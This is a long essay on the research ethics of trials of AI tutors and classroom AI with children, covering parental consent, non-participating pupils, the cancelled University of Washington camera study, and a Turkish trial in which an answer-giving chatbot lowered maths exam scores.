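Asking the other parent can be dangerous when there has been violence at home. SACHRP allows researchers to treat an abusive parent as unavailable, based on what the first parent tells them. Other rules are stricter. *The effects of parental components in a trauma-focused cognitive behavioral based therapy* describes a trial with children exposed to violence between their parents, in which the law required both parents' consent. Some mothers refused contact with the father, and the parents typically argued about almost everything, including the research. The team asked for consent to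 the treatment and the study together to avoid a separate dispute about the study. Kneis concludes that if researchers know the parents are in irreconcilable conflict, they cannot assume that one speaks for both, and the child cannot take part.

A child may refuse to take part even when both parents consent. In Sweden, that refusal is final if the child understands what the research involves. American review boards can waive the child's assent on the grounds described earlier, and a second parent's consent does not add to those grounds.

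A trial of a digital game for siblings of disabled children shows a simple way to collect both parents' signatures. According to *The effectiveness of the serious game "Broodles" for siblings of children*, the researchers emailed one parent an information letter and a simpler version to discuss with the child. The other parent with custody also had to sign the child's form. The family could ask a research assistant questions and then hand over the form at the start of the first assessment. This gives parents time to talk to each other and a deadline they are unlikely to forget. The trial did not involve an AI tutor or take place in a school, but a school could copy much of the procedure.

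### What a second signature does to the sample

Requiring both parents to consent can shrink a trial's sample. Suppose a team invites 400 pupils to a trial of an AI tutor, and 60 per cent return a form with one parent's signature. That gives the team 240 pupils. If 80 per cent of those families also supply the other parent's signature, a two-parent rule leaves 192. These rates are invented.

The smallest effect a trial can reliably detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so going from 240 pupils to 192 increases it by about 12 per cent. With two equal groups, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the smallest detectable gain rises from about 0.36 to 0.40 standard deviations of the test score. To get back to 240 pupils at the same return rates, the team would have to invite 500.

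The loss matters less when an experiment randomises whole classes, because precision then depends more on the number of classes than on the number of pupils in each. If the 400 pupils sit in 16 classes of 25, requiring a second signature reduces the average class from 15 participants to 12, but there are still 16 classes. Assuming that a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes, the smallest detectable effect grows by just under 3 per cent.

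Requiring both parents to agree can hamper a study more than researchers would expect from a power calculation. In *Recommendations for clinical research in children presenting to primary care out-of-hours services*, Weghorst, Holtman and colleagues (2021) describe a Dutch trial of an anti-vomiting drug in children aged six months to six years. Of 834 children with the right diagnosis, 325 arrived with only one parent. The ethics committee eventually let the second parent agree by phone and post the signed form later, and recruitment rose from seven children a month to ten. Even so, the forms for 16 of the 194 randomised children never came, despite repeated calls. The team had to exclude these children, although eight had already received the drug and some families had filled in the study diary.

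Those children bore the burdens of research without contributing to the result. The same could happen in a school trial that let pupils start using the tutor on a verbal agreement. Starting early would be harder to justify in an algebra trial, which can wait two weeks for signed forms to arrive by post, than in a trial treating children who are vomiting.

Requiring a second signature may also change who is in the sample, since children whose parents live apart are presumably more likely to drop out. Weghorst and colleagues followed 70 eligible children outside the drug trial and found them broadly similar to those in it, except that they had fewer risk factors for dehydration. This is mildly reassuring about their trial, but they did not compare family circumstances, where researchers running a school study would expect the difference.

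### Whether the second signature is worth it

The main argument for requiring both parents to agree is that parents with joint custody have equal rights over the child. If a school accepts one signature, the parent who favours the study can decide for both, and the other may learn about it only afterwards. A second parent reading the consent form may also notice something the first missed, such as a line about what the company will do with the chat logs.

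Parents seem to value the rule, at least when the stakes are high, even though it makes more work for them too. In *Clinical trials in neonates*, a European survey about research on newborn babies, 88 per cent of parent representatives and 69 per cent of clinicians strongly agreed that both parents should have to sign before any trial procedure, unless the study plan specifies otherwise. But a drug trial on a newborn is a very different decision from ten weeks of algebra, so the survey is weak evidence of how parents would feel about the rule in a school experiment.

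*Die Helikopter-Eltern der Forschung* ("The Helicopter Parents of Research"), a 2025 article by the German psychologists Kranhold, Neuhoff and colleagues, opposes heavy consent requirements, arguing that efforts to protect children are shutting many of them out of studies, especially those from less educated families. It points out that German market researchers do not need both parents' consent, and that their guidelines do not always require even one parent's for 14- to 17-year-olds. It is hard to see why it should be easier for a company to ask teenagers about shopping than for a university to ask them about their mental health. But the comparison could equally support stricter rules for market research. Much of the article also concerns long legal forms and slow approvals, which would remain even if only one parent had to sign.

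For a supervised tutor that poses minimal risk, the case against a universal two-parent rule seems stronger. The rule would let an estranged parent veto a small matter, make the parent who provides daily care get the other's signature, and disproportionately exclude children from separated families. The German approach, in which requirements become stricter as risk increases, suits such trials better than a rule based on custody alone. A team can still address its letter to both parents and respect an objection from either, which is close to what the British funders recommend.

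Using pupils' conversations to train a company's model is a different decision from joining the trial, because a parent who objects later cannot undo the training. The team could accept one parent's signature for the trial and require both parents' signatures for training. If only one parent signed, the child could still take part in the study, but the child's logs would be kept out of the training data.

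## Pupils who do not take part: the University of Washington classroom camera study

A pupil whose parents refuse consent, or never return the form, usually spends the lesson in the same room as the pupils who take part. In a trial of an algebra tutor, the teacher can give that pupil a worksheet, but keeping a child out of a film of the whole class is harder. In May 2026 news broke that the University of Washington had cancelled a study in which preschool teachers would have worn cameras to help build an AI system. Parents had objected, and at least one could not find out whether the cameras would still film children who had opted out.

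### The planned recordings

Gail Joseph, who specialises in early childhood education, led the study with the university's Cultivate Learning team. In the permission form, which circulated online as *Notice Given to Parents*, the researchers told parents that the lead teacher might wear a small camera that recorded roughly what the teacher saw, and that they might also put a fixed camera in the room. They planned up to four morning visits in one month and would film for up to 150 minutes each time, or at most ten hours per class.

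The team wanted to develop AI that could assess the quality of interaction between teachers and children. Trained staff would watch the videos and score them with established classroom observation tools. The team would then train its own AI models on the scored videos, and AI tools would score the same videos and give reasons for the scores. Teachers would receive a written summary based on the human scores.

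The form also listed other uses, and the researchers did not limit themselves to that list. They wanted to study how individual children experienced the classroom, show short clips in publications, talks and demonstration videos, and share clips with other researchers through a restricted dataset. They promised to blur faces and remove names from the audio "whenever possible". *Researchers Wanted Preschool Teachers to Wear Cameras to Train AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes Faith Boninger, co-director of the National Education Policy Center, who wanted to know who might receive the data, how long the team would keep it and who was paying for the research. She had seen only part of the letter and acknowledged that the answers might exist.

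The researchers assured parents that the children would do nothing outside their usual routine. The recording was the whole intervention, unlike in a tutor trial, where the pupils' work changes, so a child whom no camera recorded would have had an ordinary morning.

### Opt-in or opt-out

Cox's article, published by the news site 404 Media on 18 May 2026, originally described the study as opt-out. The site later changed the wording. The current version attributes that description to one parent and adds the university's position that a class could take part only if all the children had permission.

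The form is consistent with either an opt-in or an opt-out process. The researchers ask for the parent's permission, but they also write that the child's classroom "is participating" and that parents may decline or withdraw. The two pages that became public contain no instructions for giving permission.

The university's two spokespeople also described slightly different rules. According to *Notice Given to Parents*, Jackson Holtz said that one family's decision to opt out would exclude the entire class. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Parents Revolt After College Tries Surveillance Experiment On Kids, Report Shows*, David Rey said the team needed permission for every child and would have excluded a class if any parent did not provide it. Either rule would exclude a class if a family refused, but if a family never replied, Rey's rule would exclude the class and Holtz's might not.

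American research rules do not treat silence as parental consent, so an opt-out version of the study would have needed a waiver from the ethics board. Northeastern University's *Research in K-12 schools* (2024) allows opt-out consent only if the study poses no risk, the researchers cannot practicably do it another way, and both the board and the school agree. Recording hours of identifiable video of small children would be hard to describe as posing no risk.

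The parent who spoke to Cox also worried that many families at the school were migrants who did not speak English as a first language and had not received the form in their own languages. Northeastern University expects researchers to find another way to inform parents when many of them do not read English. Informing these parents matters more when consent is opt-out, because a parent who cannot read the form then counts as having agreed.

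A parent also learned, after asking questions, that children who opted out would wear stickers. Nobody told the parent whether the cameras would still film those children. This parent is the only source for the sticker plan, which is hard to reconcile with the university's rule. If one refusal kept a whole class out of the study, no child in a filmed class would need a sticker. The stickers may have been meant for children who withdrew after filming began, or someone at the school may have misunderstood the plan. They would make most sense if the team had intended to film classes that included children who did not have permission to take part.

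PetaPixel's *Plan For Teachers to Record Children For AI Training Purposes Scrapped* (2026) carries the university's announcement. Holtz said the university had terminated the study because of parents' early responses and was no longer seeking participation at any site. Rey said the team had still been identifying sites. Holtz also described the first contact with families as a way to learn how they would feel about such a project. It was sensible to find this out, but the form was a poor way to ask because it told parents that their child's class was already participating.

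### When one refusal excludes a class

Under the university's rule, no child would have to sit out while a camera filmed the others, but the rule would also have excluded many classes. If each of 20 families has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that they all agree and the class qualifies is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. That chance rises to about 82 per cent if each family has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, and falls to about 12 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance.

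If 95 per cent of parents consented, the team would have to approach about 28 classes, with 560 children between them, to film ten. The parents of some 532 children would agree, but the team could film only 200, leaving out about 330 whose parents had said yes.

In this calculation, the share of classes that qualify also depends heavily on how families that never reply are counted. At the response rates in the invented algebra trial, where about a third of the forms never came back, 49 per cent of 20-pupil classes would qualify if only a refusal excludes a class. If every family has to say yes, fewer than one class in 18,000 would qualify. The rule Rey described is therefore workable only if somebody gets an answer from every family.

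Parents talk to each other, so refusals probably cluster in certain classes. Clustering raises the share of classes that qualify, since ten refusals in one class exclude fewer classes than ten refusals spread across ten classes. But it could bias the sample. If classes with many migrant families drop out more often because parents cannot read the form, the AI would learn what good teaching looks like mostly from other classrooms.

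The rule also puts pressure on a family that wants to refuse, because its refusal affects everyone else in the class. The teacher loses the written summary, and other parents may guess who objected. Researchers could reduce this pressure by telling the school that they have not selected the class, without giving a reason.

Researchers can avoid filming more children by using existing footage. Gerard, Syed and Nakamura (2025), in *Opening the Classroom Door*, evaluated AI approaches with selected videos of prekindergarten classrooms from the library of Stephanie Curenton, a researcher at Boston University. Whether the families have agreed to such a study depends on what they signed when the original researchers made the videos, possibly before anyone had thought of analysing them with AI.

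### Withdrawing from a trained model

The Washington team offered to remove any recordings that included a child whose parent changed their mind. It warned that this might not be possible if it had already used the recordings to train a model or grouped them with other data.

Withdrawal is complicated even before training begins. A recording of one child in a preschool class usually includes several others, and a child who often walks past the camera could appear in most of a morning's footage. If the parents withdrew consent, the team would have to delete all of that footage or edit the child out of each scene. To edit it, someone would have to go through footage that the child's parents no longer want anyone to watch.

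By then, copies of the footage may exist in several places. The team planned to use commercial cloud services whose contracts barred the companies from training on the videos, but a company could keep data for a limited period, such as up to 55 days, to monitor its service. Researchers can delete their own files and wait for the company's copy to expire, but they will find it harder to recall a clip from a published paper or another researcher's computer. The team also reserved the right to remove identifying details and pass the data on without asking parents again.

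If a family withdrew a child after training had begun, the researchers would have to retrain the model without the child's recordings. They could do this if they had kept a record of which videos they used for each version, and they might be able to afford it for a small research model. Whether a family can withdraw may therefore depend on the team's budget and record-keeping as well as on the technology.

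The simplest precaution is to delay training. The Washington team planned at most four visits to each class, all within a month. It could have finished filming, reminded parents of their right to withdraw, and started training a few weeks later. Parents could then have seen how the filming went and withdrawn their children before any footage was used for training.

### What the school and the researchers owe

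Pupils who do not take part need an adult to look after them, a lesson as good as everyone else's, and protection from pressure and unwanted recording. They also need someone to help if their classmates' use of the AI causes them trouble. Schools and researchers share these duties, and university guidance covers most of them.

The school is responsible for supervising pupils, as in any other lesson, but it needs to know in advance that some will need another activity. The University at Albany makes researchers responsible for arranging alternative activities with the school. These must also be available to pupils who stop halfway through, so providing an extra adult only on the first day is not enough.

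The teacher must make sure that the alternative covers the same material, and the researchers must make sure that pupils who refuse do not miss out on something useful. Northeastern University requires researchers to offer a beneficial intervention to everyone who could benefit, whether or not they agree to the research, or to guarantee it afterwards to those who did not receive it. Researchers seldom know beforehand whether an AI tutor is beneficial, which is also why control groups can be acceptable in required lessons, as in a Tennessee trial of the Khanmigo tutor. Even when the benefit is uncertain, later access to software is easy to promise.

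Some guidance seems to forbid alternative activities for non-participants. Washington State University's *Exempt Category 1 Guidance* (2022) (not from the University of Washington, where the camera study took place) generally bars researchers from moving non-participants out of the room or giving them different work in studies exempt as normal educational practice. The reasoning is that an exempt study examines a lesson the school could have taught anyway, so every pupil should get it. Saint Mary's University of Minnesota's *Best Practices for Educational Research Involving Minors as Subjects* (2025) takes a similar approach to data. A child whose parents opt out still does the normal classroom activity, but the researchers do not use the child's results. A team that has to send pupils elsewhere during the AI lesson should ask whether its study qualifies for the exemption.

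Researchers and teachers must avoid pressuring pupils. Northeastern University suggests that someone other than the pupils' own teacher should recruit them, and that the teacher should not learn who took part until after grading. It also recommends giving the whole class materials, with research tasks for some pupils and puzzles or games for others, so that nobody can see who has refused. In the algebra trial, pupils who refuse the tutor could use an ordinary maths program on the same laptops. Stanford University adds that non-participants should not feel excluded. By contrast, a sticker on a four-year-old's shirt shows everyone in the room what the parents decided.

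The researchers must also avoid collecting data from pupils who have not agreed to take part. Teachers College, Columbia University's *Research with Students in K-12 School Settings* warns that a recording of a teacher may pick up pupils' faces and voices. Researchers should reduce that risk or treat those pupils as part of the study and ask for their assent. Researchers using a fixed camera usually seat non-participants out of frame. But Washington State University points out that some pupils have legally protected disability plans that determine where they sit, and that others may walk through the shot or be heard answering a question.

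Seating plans cannot reliably keep a child out of view of a camera that the teacher wears, because the camera moves with the teacher, who has to look at children to teach them. The teacher would have to turn away from that child, which would be worse for the child, or keep switching the camera off, which would require remembering whose parents had refused. For this kind of camera, filming only classes in which every family has agreed may be the only adequate protection.

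If a classmate uses a chatbot to write something cruel about a pupil who is not in the study, the school should deal with it as it would any other unkindness. The researchers supplied the chatbot, so they should tell the school what it can produce and give staff a quick way to report problems or stop the session. Northeastern University requires researchers to address any parent's concern immediately, starting by informing the ethics board. This only helps when a parent complains, and many children never tell their parents about such incidents. The Dutch procedures for reviewing AI in education also address monitoring participants for harm. Researchers who do this should also watch for effects on the other pupils in the room.

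### Masking messages in an impostor game

The Washington plan was meant to keep children without permission out of the data entirely. Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, instead handled missing consent after the activity. They built a chat game to study how American middle schoolers recognise an AI that is pretending to be one of them.

Each player typed in a name, school grade, favourite animal, hobby and fun fact, which the software used to create the player's AI double. Three to five children then entered a chat with an equal number of doubles, all under code names. After 100 seconds, the children voted on whom to eliminate. Whenever anyone sent a message, each double processed the whole conversation and decided whether to reply. If it did, it drafted an answer and rewrote it to match the style of earlier messages from the child it was copying. On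 the second day of a summer camp, the researchers gave the doubles more material, including slang the children said they used. The share of correct votes rose from 79.3 per cent on the first day to 86.7 per cent on the second, though chance could explain the increase.

The researchers asked parents for consent by email after registration and asked the children for assent just before the game. They excluded the data of children without parental consent. If a child lacked parental consent or had not assented, they replaced the child's messages in the transcripts with a tag marking the writer as non-consenting. They replaced all players' names with random codes, and they share the transcripts only with researchers who have ethics approval or a letter showing that they do not need it.

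Masking preserves a conversation better than deletion does. If one speaker's lines are deleted, the replies to them stop making sense. The tag lets a reader see that somebody spoke and who answered. Schumacher and colleagues later asked language models to pick out the humans in the transcripts and told the models not to let the masked messages affect their decision.

But a team can only mask a message that a child has already sent, so some children without valid consent appear to have played. The doubles ran on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model available only through a company's servers. The researchers stored and analysed their data on university servers, but the children's messages had to leave those servers during the game for the doubles to work. By the time anyone added a tag, an AI had processed the child's words and probably imitated them. Thorough masking would also have to cover other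 players' messages, which could contain the child's details, and the lines of the double, which was designed to repeat them.

The game also upset some players. One child was frightened when a double used a slang phrase that nobody had taught it. Another typed "I like d" and was scared when the AI guessed dinosaurs. The researchers watched for distress and used the closing discussion and group interviews to explain how the AI worked. Because they recorded the interviews, a frightened child without consent would have needed a separate conversation to get that explanation.

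At the first event, an after-school programme, a child without consent could have joined one of the six other AI activities without standing out, since 41 of the 70 children who had agreed to take part in the research did not play the impostor game. This weakens the case for letting such a child play anyway, although all 29 players agreed that the game was a fun way to learn about AI, and it seems harsh to send a child away because a parent missed an email.

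### Compulsory homework with voluntary data use

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, separated the activity from the research more clearly. Nine biology classes of 15- and 16-year-olds in Japan received homework over the winter break. Pupils answered seven multiple-choice questions on a website, read AI-written feedback on their answers, rated it, and tried again until they were right. The homework was compulsory, but pupils could refuse to let the researchers use their data. According to the consent form, those who refused would still receive the AI feedback and suffer no disadvantage. The parents, the headteacher and the ethics boards also approved the study, and 321 pupils agreed to share their data.

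GPT-5, another OpenAI model, wrote all 222 pieces of feedback before the homework began, and the website displayed the matching text when a pupil chose an answer. This protected the pupils' privacy better than the impostor game did, because the model never received anything they wrote. The researchers could also check the feedback in advance, which they could not have done with a live tutor's replies. They found no factual errors, but 29 of the texts indirectly gave away the correct answer.

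The homework was still an experiment, because the website randomly chose one of six feedback styles for each question. The plainest style told pupils whether they were right and explained the reasoning. Other styles added praise, a checklist of steps or university-level ideas. After a wrong first answer, 64.2 per cent of pupils who saw the plainest feedback corrected themselves on the next attempt, compared with 48.6 per cent of those who saw praise and 46.9 per cent of those who saw the checklist.

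Pupils who refused to take part also received randomly chosen feedback, unless the website treated them differently. Some would have got a version about 17 percentage points less likely to help them on the next try. The harm is small, since the homework did not count towards grades and everyone could keep trying. The researchers also measured only immediate corrections, and feedback that is worse for those may be better for lasting understanding. But pupils could still have got worse help because of research they had refused to take part in.

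The homework also seems to have included questionnaires, because the researchers list them in the consent form among the activities pupils complete for the winter assignment. The first contained 70 yes-or-no statements about personality, including ones about lacking confidence and trusting close friends. The researchers needed the answers to compare how pupils with different personalities rated the feedback, but answering did not teach pupils biology. Under Northeastern University's guidance, a school could require the biology questions but nothing extra for the research. If pupils who refused to take part in the study still had to complete the personality test, the homework required too much of them.

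The researchers could easily fix both problems by having the website ask for consent first, then give the plain feedback, without the questionnaire, to everyone who refuses. Classmates would not notice who had refused, because pupils work alone at home. The researchers would lose nothing, because they had already promised not to use those pupils' data.

### Whether removing data protects an exposed child

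Removing a child's data prevents researchers from publishing it, sharing it or training a model on it later. These later uses are probably the main concern for many parents. The parent who spoke to Cox worried about how unknown AI tools might use and abuse her child's likeness, and keeping the child out of the recordings would have addressed this directly.

Removing a pupil's data cannot undo the learning lost to unhelpful feedback or the fright an AI double gave a child. Complete removal can also make such harm harder to find. If a tutor confuses weaker readers, and many of their parents never returned the consent form, many of the pupils who would reveal the problem are missing from the results. The school could keep a brief record of incidents involving non-participating pupils, separate from the research data, so that someone can still notice and help.

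Under the American definition, a person is a human subject only if researchers obtain information about them, so exposure alone counts for little. In Portland State University's wording, the researchers must also use, study or analyse the information, unless it is private and identifiable. A team that exposes a child to an AI tutor but collects nothing about the child could argue that the child is not a subject. By this reasoning, the child's claim to protection under the research rules weakens as researchers avoid the child's data more thoroughly, even though the child has used the same tutor as everyone else. The players in the impostor game had a stronger claim, since they typed in their names and the researchers had to obtain their messages before masking them.

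Whether leaving out a child's data is enough depends on what the child would have been doing without the study. If it would have been the same lesson with the same software, leaving out the data is enough, because the research has added nothing else. This is mostly true of the Japanese homework, apart from the random feedback and the questionnaires. But the researchers built the impostor game and brought it to the children, so a child without consent should have been given something else to do before it started.

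## The Turkish high school trial in which an AI chatbot lowered exam scores

In autumn 2023, a large high school in Turkey let researchers test two AI chatbots in its maths lessons. Pupils who practised with the plainer chatbot did worse in exams than pupils who practised with textbooks and notes. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reported the result in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The trial left some pupils worse off than an ordinary lesson would have, and removing their data afterwards would not have helped them.

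### Two chatbots and a control group

Nearly 1,000 pupils from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 per cent of the term's maths curriculum. According to a 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the teacher began each session by reviewing a topic, then the pupils practised on problems and sat a closed-book exam with similar ones. Only the practice period differed between classes.

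The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three groups for all four sessions. The control classes practised with their books and notes. The other classes got laptops with one of two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Base was told to act as a tutor and carefully follow the pupil's instructions, so it usually gave the answer to anyone who asked. GPT Tutor was given the correct solution to each problem and a teacher-written list of common mistakes, and was told to give hints but never the full solution.

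| Arm | Pupils in the main analysis | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 320 | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 242 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 277 | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Each chatbot score in the table is the control average plus the estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In the exam, the GPT Tutor pupils did about as well as the control group, while the GPT Base pupils scored 17 per cent lower. This was a drop of 5.4 points out of 100 from a low control average, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The simpler comparison that the researchers registered in advance gives a drop of 3.5 points, or about 11 per cent.

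Pupils seem to have copied answers instead of working them out. The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right 51 per cent of the time. If pupils had studied its faulty solutions and believed them, its mistakes in reasoning should have lowered their scores on the matching exam questions, but they had no noticeable effect.

The GPT Base pupils did not think they had learned less or done worse than the control group. Ethics rules rely heavily on the right to withdraw, but a pupil who has not noticed harm has no reason to withdraw.

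### Approval and consent

In their working paper, Bastani and colleagues say that the school agreed to the trial, but they do not mention an ethics board, parental consent or the pupils' assent. They may have obtained approval and consent without reporting them. They registered the trial in advance, but registration commits researchers to a plan of analysis and involves no ethical review.

Other researchers have reported their ethics approval in a sentence. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, name the ethics board that approved their experiment with undergraduates and give the protocol number. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes a university trial from the same term as the Turkish one and mentions ethics board approval and the consent of nearly 200 students.

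Readers of a school trial would also want to know whether parents had heard about the two chatbots and whether pupils could decline to use them. The team collected every message the pupils typed, their previous grades and a survey about their families and study habits. The team could easily have let pupils in the chatbot classes refuse, since they could have practised from the textbook like the control group.

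One co-author, Özge Kabakcı, a former head of the school's maths department, led the writing of the lesson materials. Her involvement probably made the lessons better and kept them close to the national syllabus. It may also have made the project harder for her former colleagues to turn down, which is a reason to have someone else ask them.

### Whether a board could have foreseen the harm

Alp Sungu, one of the lead researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that the main result surprised him and that people generally don't run a study expecting the treatment to hurt. But his co-author Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of their business school, that the team took up the subject partly because teachers were struggling with pupils who copied homework answers. The teachers worried that copying would damage pupils' understanding.

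The trial's design also shows that harm was a foreseeable possibility. The researchers built GPT Tutor to avoid giving away answers or making mistakes, so they had already identified two ways GPT Base might fail. A board comparing the two sets of instructions would have seen that only GPT Tutor's prohibited full solutions. It could not have known how many pupils would ask for answers, or whether copying would outweigh the benefit of getting help, so it could not have predicted how large the harm would be.

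That would have justified some questions. An American board considering the education exemption would have had to ask them anyway, because exempt practices must be unlikely to harm pupils' learning of required content. The board could have asked the team to measure the chatbot's accuracy on the practice problems beforehand, which needed 570 queries and no pupils. It could also have asked for a pilot in two or three classes, a simple form of the staged testing covered by the Dutch procedures for reviewing AI in education. The pilot would have shown the researchers what pupils typed, though it would have been too small to reveal a five-point drop in exam scores.

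### Equipoise

Any trial that finds a real difference has given some people the worse option. Medical researchers justify this with equipoise, which means uncertainty about which treatment is better. If nobody knows, assigning people at random does not knowingly deprive anyone of the better treatment. The usual test is whether informed experts disagree, since otherwise a single researcher's hunch could decide whether a trial is allowed.

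In 2023, experts could reasonably have disagreed about whether students would learn more with chatbots or textbooks. Teachers had seen students copy from chatbots, but some evidence from around that time was encouraging. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 participants, found that people who got maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent for those who got no help. However, the participants were given written help and could not ask a chatbot for answers.

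It is harder to argue that the researchers were uncertain whether GPT Base or GPT Tutor was safer, because they designed GPT Tutor as a safer version of GPT Base. A defender could reply that safeguards sometimes backfire, for example if pupils get tired of hints and give up. The better defence is that GPT Base resembled the ordinary ChatGPT that pupils could already use at home. A trial of GPT Tutor alone would have found no effect on exam scores and would not have tested the chatbot that worried the teachers.

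Researchers still need consent under equipoise, because a family may understand that experts are divided but prefer the textbook anyway, particularly when the exam counts towards the child's grade, as it did in this trial.

### What the consent form should have said

A form that invited parents to let their child "try an AI tutor that helps with maths" would have misled them, because it would have presented one side of the disagreement as a fact. Parents needed to know that the effect could go either way. The researchers could have written something like this:

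> We will choose at random whether your child's class practises with textbooks or with one of two AI chatbots. One chatbot gives hints, and the other may give full answers. Some teachers expect chatbots to help pupils learn, and others expect pupils to learn less. We do not know who is right. Your child may do worse in the exams after using a chatbot than after using a textbook. If a class falls behind, we will offer extra teaching on the same topics.

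Pupils who read this warning might use the chatbot more carefully than usual, which would make the trial underestimate the harm. Researchers could reduce this problem by telling pupils that the effect is uncertain without mentioning copying, and by explaining the full reasoning after the last exam. Omitting the risk of worse results from the parents' letter would be much harder to defend, because that risk is probably the fact most likely to change a parent's mind.

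### Checking for harm during the trial

In a long medical trial, an independent committee often reviews the results at set points and can end the trial early. A stopping rule, written before the trial starts, sets how strong the evidence must be for the committee to do so. Bastani and colleagues do not describe an interim check or a stopping rule in the working paper, although their four sessions, each with its own exam, would have suited one.

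A strict stopping rule would not have stopped the trial early. If researchers test for a difference at the usual 5 per cent level after each of four sessions, they have about a 13 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so stopping rules usually require stronger evidence at early checks. One common rule stops a trial only if the difference is at least three times its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The harm from GPT Base was about 2.5 standard errors even after all four sessions.

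A school has good reason to act on weaker evidence of harm, because it can easily go back to textbooks. Suppose the team had agreed to withdraw GPT Base if its users' exam scores trailed the control group's by at least one standard error after two sessions. The team would have had about a one in six chance of withdrawing a harmless chatbot. If the true drop were 5.4 points, the chance of withdrawal would have been roughly three in four, assuming the sessions gave independent results. Withdrawal at that point would have halved the affected classes' exposure.

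But with half the data, a drop of that size could easily have been statistically insignificant, and sceptics could have dismissed it as chance. Stopping early protects the pupils in the trial but makes it less likely to help pupils elsewhere, who benefit only if the result is convincing.

The chat logs gave an earlier warning than the exams. In the first session, 38 per cent of GPT Base pupils' opening messages just repeated the question and another 29 per cent asked for the answer. Someone reading the logs that evening could have seen that many pupils weren't using the chatbot as a tutor. That wouldn't have proved they were learning less, but it would have been enough reason to mark the first exams quickly.

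The researchers could also have spread the risk more evenly by rotating the Turkish classes through the three arms, since each session had its own exam. In the Harvard trial, students had one lesson with the AI tutor and one in class, and the two groups swapped after a week. However, the GPT Tutor pupils learned to use their chatbot better over the four sessions, and the researchers would have had trouble seeing this if classes had kept switching.

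### Making up for the lost learning

The practice periods lasted at most about 40 minutes, so no pupil used GPT Base for much more than two and a half hours in total. The exams followed immediately, and nobody knows whether the gap persisted. The harm was small by the standards of medical research, and a teacher could probably have undone much of it with a review lesson on each of the four topics.

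The researchers do not mention such lessons in the working paper. They could have offered them to every GPT Base class, but they would have had to include all the pupils, because a trial measures an average effect and cannot show which pupils would have scored higher with a textbook. Researchers need to budget for the lessons from the start, because by the time they have analysed their results, the grant may have run out and the class may have moved on to another topic.

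The pupils also needed to hear the result, because those who used GPT Base might otherwise have kept studying the same way at home.

The trial also affected pupils' grades, and the control group may have been hurt most. Practice and exam scores both counted towards final grades, so that pupils would take both seriously. The working paper does not give the weights. If the two counted equally, GPT Base pupils would have finished about 4 points ahead of the control group on average, despite learning less, and GPT Tutor pupils about 18 points ahead. Teachers could have corrected this by grading pupils only against others in the same arm, or by giving credit for effort during practice.

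### The harm outside the trial

The strongest defence of the trial is that pupils were already using chatbots to do their maths. Without a control group, their teachers would have seen only better homework, and the same harm would have continued unmeasured in many more schools.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development used the trial in its 2026 education report to illustrate the risk of handing mental effort over to AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*. Such evidence is scarce. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a review of more than 800 studies of AI in schools that found only 20 high-quality studies of its causal effect on learning.

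This is a convincing reason to run the trial, but it does not excuse every part of the design. The pupils who were harmed were not the ones who stood to gain most from the knowledge. The researchers could easily have added review lessons, a frank letter and fairer grading while keeping the comparison intact. An American review board would also have to be careful with the argument that pupils copy from ChatGPT anyway. That may show that pupils already face the risk in daily life, but a pupil copying at home is different from a school providing the means to copy in a required lesson.

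Later trials have had mixed results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that a guided AI tutor raised maths scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation in a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Contractor and Reyes found that undergraduates with ordinary AI tools did better on unaided tests, and that the gains lasted a week for those who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Researchers can therefore still claim equipoise for many designs, but it would be difficult to claim it again for a chatbot that gives answers in high school maths unless they had a specific reason to expect a different result. A more accurate model would not be reason enough, since copying did more harm than the chatbot's mistakes.

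### When teachers get the tool and pupils bear the result

Sungu went on to study what happens when teachers use AI to prepare lessons. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish middle and high schools an AI teaching assistant, and reported the trial in June 2026 in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. The trial involved 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils over ten weeks in spring 2025, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*.

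*The Classroom AI Reality Check*, on the education blog publicanpolicy, explains that the researchers randomised 85 subject departments in 14 schools because teachers in a department often share materials. Some departments carried on as usual, some got the assistant, and some got the assistant plus regular emails encouraging them to use it. The assistant drew on Turkey's official curriculum, and teachers had an hour's training. About two-thirds of their conversations with it were about producing materials such as homework and tests, and the median conversation contained only two requests from the teacher.

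Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, interesting and important, and their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations. Average exam results did not change significantly, but they fell by 0.129 standard deviations among pupils whose teachers' classes had already been doing worse than others in the department. The educational psychologist Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that those pupils' confidence fell by 0.183 standard deviations. Teachers in the control group could use other AI tools, so the trial compared this assistant with whatever teachers chose for themselves.

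The teachers are clearly research subjects, since the researchers gave them a tool and recorded how they used it. The pupils never used the tool, but they are also subjects under the American definition because the researchers changed their lessons and collected information about them through surveys and exams. They also qualify under the more direct test in the Ottawa Statement on cluster trials, which is whether the intervention or the data collection may affect a person's interests.

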